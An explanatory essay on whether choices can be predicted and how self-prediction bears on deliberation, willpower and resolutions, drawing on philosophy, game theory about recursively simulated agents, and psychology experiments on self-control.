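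*The Transcendental Character of Determinism* (Suppes, 1993) observes that philosophers often assume a deterministic process must be predictable, and quotes A. J. Ayer as an example. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) argues that the paradox proves only the obvious fact that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. The paradox also offers little comfort to people who find determinism alarming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, they are alarmed by the idea that the distant past fixes everything they do, whether or not anyone could predict it.

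In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a contrarian who works out the prediction for himself, without being told it, and does the opposite. He can do this because he has the same information as the predictor and is just as good at calculating. Ruth could do the same if she had a computer beside her bed that could rerun the technicians' entire forecast before nine o'clock.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied a year later that Scriven had assumed both calculations could finish in time. How much the predictor and the contrarian each have to calculate depends on how much the other does. If the technicians must follow every step of Ruth's calculation, and she must follow every step of theirs, each calculation has to be longer than the other. The technicians may be fast enough to predict her choice, or she may be fast enough to prevent this, but not both. Scriven's contrarian therefore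 gives no reason to think that anyone is unpredictable in principle.

The British brain scientist Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that a choice is in one sense open even if the brain is a deterministic machine. Suppose a scientist writes a complete and correct description of the state Ruth's brain will be in at nine o'clock. MacKay assumes that any change in what she believes involves a change in her brain. If she read the description and believed it, her brain would be in a different state, and the description would be wrong. The scientist might be able to allow for this and write a description that would be correct if she believed it. But it would then be wrong if she didn't, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it. No complete description would be correct both if she believed it and if she didn't.

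MacKay's argument works for complete descriptions of a brain, but Ruth's choice is only a small part of such a description. If she is set on refusing, "you will refuse" is true whether or not she believes it. The argument also applies to things people don't choose, such as sneezing, because a complete description of her brain during a sneeze would also change if she believed it. The argument is most relevant to choices that hearing a forecast could affect, which the table shows.

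A person can also decide to be a contrarian. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) asks whether you could adopt a policy of acting against any prediction of your behaviour announced to you, and whether anything would stop you. Most people would say that they could and that nothing would stop them. They can be right even in a deterministic world, since the box with two lights is also a contrarian.

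### Can Ruth give odds on a choice she is still making?

Suppose the technicians tell Ruth on Sunday that 700 of a thousand near copies refused. She might then put her own chance of refusing at 70 per cent. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argue that she should no longer assign that probability on Monday, when she is thinking the offer over. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak version of this thesis from a strong one. On the weak version, a person choosing between options doesn't give any of them a probability of zero or one. On the strong version, which Levi and Spohn defend, she doesn't give them any probabilities at all.

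Their main arguments assume that the bets people would accept reveal their probabilities. If Ruth thinks that rain is 70 per cent likely, then $70 is her fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, so she would be equally willing to buy or sell it at that price. Suppose that, while she is deciding about the job, a bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays $100 if she refuses it. She slightly prefers refusing. Levi points out that she can choose the ticket and the refusal together. If the ticket costs $99, she can buy it, refuse the job and be certain of a $1 profit. She would pay any price up to $100, so her fair price is $100, which corresponds to a probability of one that she will refuse.

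*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) argues that we should not let people assign probabilities to their own options if we want the principles of rational choice to be of any use. If Ruth is certain that she will refuse, Levi thinks that accepting is no longer an option for her. The principles then have nothing to rule out, because the only option left is the one they recommend.

Spohn argues that whether people should bet on their own acts depends on how much they stand to gain, not on the odds. Suppose Ruth has a job offer, and refusing it is worth $4,000 more to her than accepting. A bookmaker sells tickets that pay out if she accepts. One costs $10,000 and pays $15,000. Her profit would be $5,000, so she should buy it and accept the job. Another costs $4,000 and pays $6,000, which is the same ratio of price to prize. Her profit would be only $2,000, so she should skip the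 ticket and refuse the job. Since the ratio doesn't determine which bets she would take, Spohn infers that she has no subjective probability for accepting.

Hájek argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that the problem lies in the bets. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. But if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, his confidence would drop sharply, because he can imagine himself awake and panicking at five in the morning. The bet changes the confidence it is supposed to measure, and the bookmaker's tickets interfere with Ruth's decision in the same way.

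Rabinowicz agrees, and describes a bet that would not interfere with the choice. Ruth agrees to trade a ticket for $70 that pays $100 if she refuses, but has no idea whether the bookmaker will make her buy it or sell it. Because she doesn't know which, the agreement gives her no extra motive to refuse or accept. If her probability of refusing is 0.7, she expects to break even on either side. If it is 0.8, she would lose $10 on average by selling, so if she is cautious she won't agree. The price at which she would agree therefore reveals her probability. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely completely uncertain about what a bookmaker will ask of them.

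He also objects that Levi has shown only that Ruth would buy the ticket and refuse the job together. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. Similarly, Ruth might not pay $99 for the ticket if she thought she might still accept the job. Levi answers that while she is deliberating she controls both the refusal and the purchase, so she cannot have this doubt. That may be right about the moment of choosing, but people often fail to do what they intended, as when they buy a gym membership and then don't go.

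Despite his slogan, Levi allows that a person can have probabilities for her options without contradicting herself, but he calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Spohn agrees that these probabilities have no role, because a person chooses the act she likes most, however likely she is to choose it. Rabinowicz replies that they can save time, since Ruth needn't think for long about an option that looks unattractive and she is very unlikely to choose. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* concludes that many such disagreements are about how to use words like "belief", "intention" and "prediction".

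The strong thesis, however, has a consequence for copies that is hard to accept. Hájek imagines having a twin who he believes will choose as he does. If he may not assign a probability to his own choice, he may not assign one to his twin's choice either, because the two probabilities must be equal. Ruth would also have to stop assigning a probability to her exact copy's refusal as soon as she began to deliberate, though a technician with no more evidence could continue to assign one. No change in either woman's situation explains this.

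A more modest rule seems right, which is that Ruth should not treat the probability that she will refuse as a reason to refuse. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a reply that such reasoning is always fallacious, but that we can avoid it and still assign probabilities to our acts, as long as we don't use an act's probability to calculate its value. Ruth can still learn from what her copies thought. If one refused because it remembered how the firm had treated a friend, that treatment is a reason for her to refuse too, and it would be just as good a reason if the other 999 had accepted.

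### Agents who watch a simulation of their own game

When the technicians tell each new copy what the last one chose, they create a chain in which each copy knows a little more than the one before. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a chain like this for two AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents need not be copies of each other. Before they choose, both see a simulation of the two of them playing the same game.

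A single simulation does not help two agents cooperate. If the simulated agents are not shown a simulation, any agents who see one know that they are real. Neither can then influence the other's choice, so both defect, whatever they saw.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, in which the agents watch another, and so on. At each level, the device has, say, a 1 per cent chance of running no further simulation, so the chain eventually stops. The innermost pair chooses first, without seeing a simulation. The pair above watches those choices and then makes its own, and this continues up to the real pair, who have seen every choice below them. Only the real pair's choices determine the payoffs, which are all that any of the agents care about.

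None of the agents can tell whether there is another level above. Suppose that the payoffs are those of Ruth's two buttons, and that each agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection, in which case it defects. An agent who has seen only cooperation has a 1 per cent chance of being real. If it is real, defecting earns it $1,001,000. If it is simulated, the agents above it will see the defection and defect as well, so its real counterpart will get only $1,000. Defecting is therefore worth

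0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000,

and cooperating is worth $1,000,000. A causal theorist can accept this calculation, because what a simulated agent does affects what the agents above it see. As Kovarik and colleagues point out, the agents can cooperate without settling the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

Let p be the probability that the device runs another simulation. The paper's main theorem is that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with probability p of another round after each one. This means that any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and the real choice to the last.

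The proof compares how much each round counts. Number the rounds from zero. In the repeated game, the players reach round k with probability p^k, and Kovarik and colleagues multiply all payoffs by 1 − p to put them on a common scale. Round k therefore has a weight of

p^k × (1 − p).

In the chain of simulations only the last round counts, and this is also the probability that round k is the last.

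Results about repeated games therefore apply to the simulations as well. One of these is the folk theorem, which concerns equilibria, or combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. If p is close enough to one, an equilibrium can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. Both agents may always cooperate, or one may force the other to accept a bad deal whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues expect that people would use such a device only if they all hoped to gain from it, because they would have to choose to let a program act for them.

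An agent that always did the opposite of what its simulated counterpart had just done would cause no paradox here. It would cooperate at one level of simulation and defect at the next. Its counterpart had seen one fewer simulation, so the counterpart's choice is not a forecast of the agent's own.

The agents must not know where the chain will end. If the device always ran three simulations, any agents who had seen three would know they were real and would defect. Setting a maximum but letting the chain stop earlier does not solve the problem in a prisoner's dilemma. Agents who have seen the maximum number defect regardless of what happened at lower levels, so those one level down have nothing to gain by cooperating. The same reasoning applies at every level below that.

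The simulations must also look exactly like reality to the agents, which is easy to arrange for some programs. Kovarik and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob are each willing to give generously to a charity if the other does. Each gives a trusted third party, Cecile, a program that reads a list of the results of the simulations so far and returns an amount between zero and $100,000. Cecile runs the chain of simulations and donates the amounts that the two top-level programs return. If her computer is secure, neither program can detect whether its output will determine a real donation. If the programs had to make the donations themselves by logging in to Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of both banks' systems for the simulations.

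## Can I treat my later self as a copy of me?

Each agent in a chain of simulations sees what earlier agents chose and knows that later ones may see its own choice. A person who keeps facing the same temptation is in a similar position. Suppose Ruth smokes and wants to stop. When she decides whether to have a cigarette tonight, she remembers what she did last night, and tomorrow she will remember what she did tonight. If she will choose the same way on the nights that follow, much more than one cigarette depends on tonight's decision.

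### What a later self shares with a copy

An exact copy of Ruth starts from the same state as she does and receives the same inputs. Ruth tomorrow is not an exact copy of Ruth tonight, because she will start from a different state and receive different inputs. In the notation of the proof, F produces her state tomorrow from her state tonight and everything that reaches her in between.

| | Exact copy | Near copy | Later self |
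|---|---|---|---|
| Memories and dispositions | The same | Nearly the same | Mostly the same, with additions and losses |
| Inputs | The same | Nearly the same | New, though similar situations recur |
| Does my choice affect hers? | No | No | Yes |
| Does she know what I chose? | Only by inference | Only by inference | She usually remembers |

The first and third steps of the original argument therefore fail, and tomorrow's Ruth is not guaranteed to match tonight's. Much of the second step still holds, because most of her values and habits will last until tomorrow. So tonight's choice can still be evidence about tomorrow's. How strong that evidence is depends on how alike the two evenings are and how much Ruth already knows about herself.

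Control over a later self is easier to understand than control over a copy. Leslie and his double could only "quasi-cause" each other's throws. Ruth can causally affect tomorrow's choice by throwing out her cigarettes, or by smoking one tonight and strengthening the habit, but tomorrow she can't affect tonight's choice. So a causal theorist who ignores an isolated copy still has good reason to consider her later self.

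The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a person's successive selves resemble the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Warren Quinn developed the case from an example of Derek Parfit's. A person wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Every day for ten years, she may turn it up one setting and collect $1,000, or leave it alone and get nothing. She can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so it seems rational to turn it up each day. After ten years she has more than $3.6 million and is in such pain that she would give it all back to return to the first setting.

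Unlike Ruth and her copy at the buttons, these selves act one after another, and each knows what the earlier ones did. They also usually care about one another, but the problem remains because each increase still seems harmless. Part of the copy argument does help, because tomorrow the wearer will face almost the same choice with almost the same mind. If "one more setting can't hurt" persuades her today, that is good evidence that it will persuade her tomorrow too, so she should consider where she will end up if she keeps acting on it.

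### Willpower as self-prediction

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has built a theory of willpower on this kind of reasoning. It starts from the way people discount future rewards. Suppose that a reward's present value to Ruth is

value = amount / (1 + delay in days).

Someone offers her $50 now or $90 tomorrow. The $50 is worth 50 to her and the $90 is worth 90/2, or 45, so she takes the $50. If she had considered the same offer ten days earlier, the $50 would have been worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the $90 would have been worth 90/12, or 7.5, so she would have planned to wait. With these numbers, she prefers the $50 only in the last six hours before it is due.

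This formula is hyperbolic, which means that value falls steeply over the first few days and slowly after that. Now suppose that the offer recurs every ten days and that Ruth treats the next four occasions as a single choice between always taking the $50 and always waiting. Their present values are:

| | Today | In 10 days | In 20 days | In 30 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $50 | 50.0 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 58.5 |
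| Always wait for the $90 | 45.0 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 59.4 |

Waiting is now worth more to her overall. She still values today's $50 more than tomorrow's $90, but the three later choices are far enough away that she prefers the larger reward in each. In a series of three, taking the $50 would still be worth slightly more.

Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, point out that only hyperbolic and similar curves predict this effect. If Ruth's valuation instead halved with every day of delay, the $90 would be worth $45 today, as before. But the delay to each later pair would shrink both rewards by the same factor, so she would prefer the $50 in every pair and in any sum of pairs.

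The table leaves out the most attractive plan, which is to take the $50 today and wait on every later occasion. It is worth 64.4. Smokers who mean to stop after one last cigarette follow the same plan. Ruth has a reason to wait today only if today's choice changes what she should expect on the later occasions.

Waiting today is worth 5 less to her than taking the $50. Waiting on all three later occasions is worth about 5.9 more to her now than taking the $50 each time. She should therefore wait today only if doing so raises her chance of waiting on each later occasion by more than 85 percentage points. In a series of ten occasions, the threshold would be 52 points.

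Today's choice rarely provides that much evidence. If Ruth thought every chance of waiting from 0 to 1 was equally likely, she should put her chance of waiting next time at two thirds after waiting once and one third after giving in once, a difference of 33 percentage points. If she already had ten such choices to go by, one more would make a difference of only about 8 points. Evidence alone would be enough only if she thought she was either almost certain to wait every time or almost certain never to.

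This difficulty underlies the objection that one lapse need not predict the next. Bratman has made a related objection to Ainslie. If today's choice is only evidence of later ones, and doesn't influence them, then a person who waits for the sake of the series is reasoning like someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists would say that she is giving up a reward now only to get good news about her later choices.

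People sometimes put up with discomfort to get good news about themselves. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) cites an experiment in which George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to hold a hand in very cold water. Some had come to believe that tolerating the pain was a sign of a healthy heart, and others that it was a sign of an unhealthy one. The first group kept their hands in longer than before and the second took them out sooner, though this could not change the condition of their hearts.

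Ainslie's account doesn't need this habit, because Ruth's later selves remember what she did. If she takes the $50 today, she may conclude in ten days that she is someone who takes the $50. The later rewards for waiting will then seem out of reach, and she will compare only 50 with 45. If she waits today, the whole series will still seem within reach. Today's choice changes the later ones by changing what she expects of herself, and a causal theorist can count that as an effect.

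Both waiting and not waiting can sustain themselves in this way. If Ruth is confident that she will wait, she has a reason to wait, and if she doubts it, she loses that reason, much as a suggestible person makes whichever forecast she hears come true. Ainslie accepts in *"Eyes open" self-control* that nobody can work out what people will prefer from their incentives alone, because people keep predicting themselves like this. Ruth must also be unable to foresee where the series will end, as with the chain of simulations.

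### A model of personal rules

The economists Bénabou and Tirole think Ainslie's explanation of why one lapse leads to another is "elusive", and propose a mathematical one, in which people who make rules for themselves, such as smoking only after meals, don't know exactly how strong their wills are. They judge by their past behavior, so a lapse damages their reputation with themselves.

The model covers two periods, such as two weekends. The numbers in this example are invented. On Saturday morning Ruth can smoke straight away, which is worth 4 to her, or try to get through the day without smoking. If she tries but gives in that afternoon, the day is worth 6. If she holds out, she gains 14 in later benefits but suffers a craving that subtracts 4, so the day is worth 10.

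In the afternoon, the craving feels worse than it will seem afterwards. It feels as bad as losing 5 units of benefit if Ruth is strong-willed, and 9 if she is weak-willed. Holding out brings 8 more units of benefit than giving in. So if this were the only weekend, a strong-willed Ruth would hold out and a weak-willed Ruth would give in.

Next Saturday morning she will feel tempted to smoke again, and smoking straight away will feel worth 8. She will try to abstain only if she thinks it at least 50 per cent likely that she is strong-willed, because at 50 per cent trying is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Suppose she now thinks it 60 per cent likely. If she gives in this weekend and remembers it, she will decide she is weak-willed and won't try next time.

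A remembered lapse therefore costs a weak-willed Ruth 2, the difference between trying for half a day and not trying at all. Giving in this afternoon would make her better off by only 1, the difference between a craving that feels like 9 and benefits of 8. If λ is the probability that she will remember the lapse, she holds out when

2λ > 1,

so she holds out if she is more likely than not to remember it. Keeping a written record of every cigarette would help her by raising λ.

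The model depends on Ruth forgetting how the craving felt. On Saturday afternoon she can tell from the craving how weak her will is, so she would learn nothing new by giving in, as in the tickle defence. A week later she can no longer recall the feeling and has only her act to judge by, so on Saturday she holds out to influence what her later self will believe. Bénabou and Tirole support the assumption about forgetting with studies of patients whose later accounts of painful medical procedures differed systematically from their reports at the time.

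A weak-willed Ruth who holds out on the first weekend still gives in on the second, because the model has no third weekend for which she would need to protect her reputation. Her two selves act differently even though they have the same strength of will. So although she held out because she feared what a lapse would reveal, holding out once is weak evidence that she will do so again.

A lapse may also reveal little about Ruth's will. Bénabou and Tirole let the strength of the craving vary, so she may have smoked because her will is weak or because she had just come from a funeral. In the second case she has little reason to expect a lapse on an ordinary Saturday. But if she allows herself excuses, she may find one every Saturday. A rule with no exceptions avoids this. But in the model, people who doubt their own will and can't easily check their excuses may follow rules so rigidly that they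 treat every small choice as a test of their will. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain miserliness and some cases of overwork.

### Do people wait longer when choices come in a series?

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested Ainslie's idea in 2001. According to Bénabou and Tirole, the experimenters first found two sums for each person such that the person preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum in 16 days to the smaller one in 10. They then offered the same immediate choice again and truthfully said they would repeat it after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days. Each person could choose differently every time. A third now chose to wait for the larger sum.

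A second group also heard that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time, and 46 per cent switched to waiting. A third group had to make one choice for the whole series, and 84 per cent switched. The experiment was too small to show that the difference between 33 and 46 per cent was more than chance. Some people would probably have changed their answers anyway, as people often do when asked a question twice.

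*Building blocks of self-control* (Ainslie and Monterosso, 2003) reports an experiment on eight rats. One lever gave them sugar solution at once, and the other gave it after three seconds. Ainslie and Monterosso measured how much immediate solution the rats liked as much as a standard delayed amount. In one condition, each press delivered the chosen reward once, and in the other, three times in a row. The rats tolerated the delay better when each press delivered three rewards.

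Stein and Madden ran a larger test online with 252 American adults and imaginary money. They varied the delay until each person was indifferent between $500 now and $1,000 later, which happened at 266 days on average. When they split the same totals into three pairs of instalments, with the same delay between the smaller and larger payment in each pair, the average rose to 443 days. With nine pairs it rose to 715. These increases were close to what the hyperbolic formula predicts, but people varied too much for Stein and Madden to conclude that the formula was right. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains in Cigarette Smokers* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2022) studied 302 smokers and found that bundling had a larger effect on choices about losing money than on choices about gaining it.

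The rats and the online participants settled the whole series with one choice, so they had no later choices to predict. These results support the arithmetic in the table of four occasions. They don't show that people who can choose each time will treat today's choice as a precedent.

Fewer experiments address that question. In *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues gave 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers four choices, made two weeks apart, between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. According to Stein and Madden, the smokers became significantly more willing to wait when it was suggested to them that their present choices predicted their later ones. In Kirby and Guastello's research, the same suggestion worked for food but fell short of significance for money. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay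 discounting* counts four bundling experiments, three with positive results.

Seeing a choice as part of a series can also weaken self-control. In other experiments, people who knew they would soon face similar choices exercised less self-control in the first one. Someone who expects to choose the healthy breakfast for the rest of the week may feel free to have the pastry today. She has the 64.4 plan in mind and trusts her later selves to carry it out. Seeing the series seems to strengthen her will if she takes today's choice as a forecast of the later ones, and to weaken it if she expects the later ones to make up for today's.

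### How well do people forecast their own conduct?

That confidence is often misplaced. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked Cornell students whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity sale. Eighty-three per cent said they would, and the students guessed, on average, that 56 per cent of their peers would. After the sale, 43 per cent said they had bought one. In another of their studies, people predicted that they would give away an average of $2.44 of a $5 payment and that others would give $1.83. People who actually had the money gave an average of $1.53.

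Epley and Dunning then told participants how much some of the others had actually given. The participants lowered their guesses about other people but hardly changed their predictions about themselves. They seem to have treated the figures as information only about other people.

Ruth does have some useful information about herself that nobody else has. In later experiments, Epley and Dunning (2006) found that people's predictions about themselves were too favourable on average, while their predictions about others were nearly right. But self-predictions better distinguished those who would act from those who wouldn't. A student who said she would certainly do something was more likely to do it than one who had doubts, even though both were too optimistic.

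The excess optimism comes largely from trusting intentions. Derek Koehler and Connie Poon (2006) found that people's predictions followed the strength of their present intentions much more closely than their behaviour did. Erik Helzer and Dunning (2012) found that students predicting their own exam marks gave a lot of weight to the mark they were aiming for. They relied more on earlier marks when predicting someone else's result, and were more accurate. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) found that students also neglected past experience when predicting when they would finish a thesis. On average, they expected to need 34 days and took 56.

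People also find it hard to foresee a temptation while they aren't feeling it. Cancer Research UK's *Smokers underestimate nicotine cravings* (2008) describes an experiment with about 100 smokers who were not interested in quitting. Those who had smoked until the session started could not foresee how strong their cravings would be when they returned. They were predicting a feeling rather than an act. DeLose (2014), in *Forecasting Self-Control*, similarly asked people to predict how difficult they would find some mathematics problems. Their predictions were accurate when made the day before, but not three days or a week before.

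So if Ruth wants to know whether she will smoke next Saturday, she should start with how often she has smoked on similar Saturdays. Her earlier selves are the nearest thing she has to copies that have already run, and Durham's mistake was to trust his resolve over that kind of record. She can then adjust the estimate if something relevant has changed, for instance if she has moved in with someone who hates smoke. Feeling more determined deserves less weight, especially if she felt the same way before her last three attempts to quit.

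Predicting what you will do can change what you later do, though, whereas a prediction about an isolated copy cannot affect the copy. Steven Sherman (1980) telephoned people and asked them to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity if someone asked. About 48 per cent said they would. When later asked to collect, 31 per cent of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with only 4 per cent of people who had not. The predictions were therefore too optimistic, but much closer to what the predictors did than to what people did without the first call. Most later experiments of this kind have found much smaller effects.

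### Should I believe that I will keep my resolution?

The philosopher Berislav Marušić discusses what to believe when you make a resolution that people often break. John Norcross and Dominic Vangarelli (1988) followed 200 people who had made New Year's resolutions. By their own account, 77 per cent had kept them for a week, and 19 per cent were still keeping them after two years. Suppose Ruth resolves to stop smoking for good, and these figures are a fair guide to her chances. If she believes she will stop, she seems to be ignoring the evidence. If she doesn't believe it, it is hard to see how she can sincerely say "I will stop".

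In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Marušić argues that Ruth can rationally believe she will stop smoking. Because stopping is up to her, she should answer whether she will stop by considering whether to. If she has good reasons to stop and decides to do so, she may believe that she will, although an observer with the same evidence should doubt it. Unlike someone who believes it will be sunny because she wants a picnic, Ruth has a say in the outcome, so her belief isn't wishful thinking in the usual sense.

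On this view, Ruth would be mistaken to treat her later self as a copy whose behaviour she could only predict. She would be looking at her own action as an onlooker does and evading responsibility for it. Marušić draws here on Jean-Paul Sartre, who considered this a form of bad faith. Marušić still thinks the evidence is relevant, because Ruth can learn from it how difficult stopping will be, and she should take that into account when deciding whether to try and how to prepare.

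Evidentialists believe that only evidence can justify a belief. They can agree that Ruth's decision matters, because people who have decided to stop smoking are more likely to stop than people who haven't. But everyone in Norcross and Vangarelli's study had made a resolution, so the 19 per cent figure already includes the effect of deciding. Ruth can't justify a higher estimate of her own chances just by pointing out that she has decided too. She needs something that distinguishes her from the others, such as a better plan.

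Evidentialists can also deny that sincerity requires belief. Bratman describes a man who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but doesn't firmly believe he will, because he knows he may cycle past it without thinking. Ruth could likewise intend to stop smoking while thinking she is fairly unlikely to succeed. Marušić can answer that the cyclist would fail by forgetting, whereas Ruth would smoke knowingly. If she says "I will stop, but I'll probably choose to start again", she sounds as though she hasn't made up her mind.

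Sartre's own example is a problem for Marušić here. A gambler has sincerely decided never to play again, but when he comes near the gaming table, he finds that yesterday's decision can't stop him and he has to make it anew. If resolutions work that way, Ruth can settle whether she smokes tonight, but not whether she will smoke in two years. That will be up to the later Ruth, who may no longer want what she wants now. The further away the choice is, the more she is like someone predicting what another person will do.

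The two views lead to different decisions about bets. Suppose an insurer offers Ruth a contract that saves her $500 if she doesn't smoke for two years and costs her $5,000 if she does. If she is entitled to believe without reservation that she will stop, she should sign. If her chance of stopping is 19 per cent, signing would cost her nearly $4,000 on average, and her sister would be right to talk her out of it. The contract might give her an extra motive to stop, but it would be a good bet only if it raised her chance above 90 per cent.

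The evidentialist seems right about the contract and anything else that depends on what Ruth will actually do. Marušić is more persuasive about the moment when she has a cigarette in her hand. Her poor record is then no reason to light it, and if she takes that record as proof that she can't stop, she may bring about the failure she predicts. She can sincerely decide to stop and still ask her sister to take away the remaining packets.
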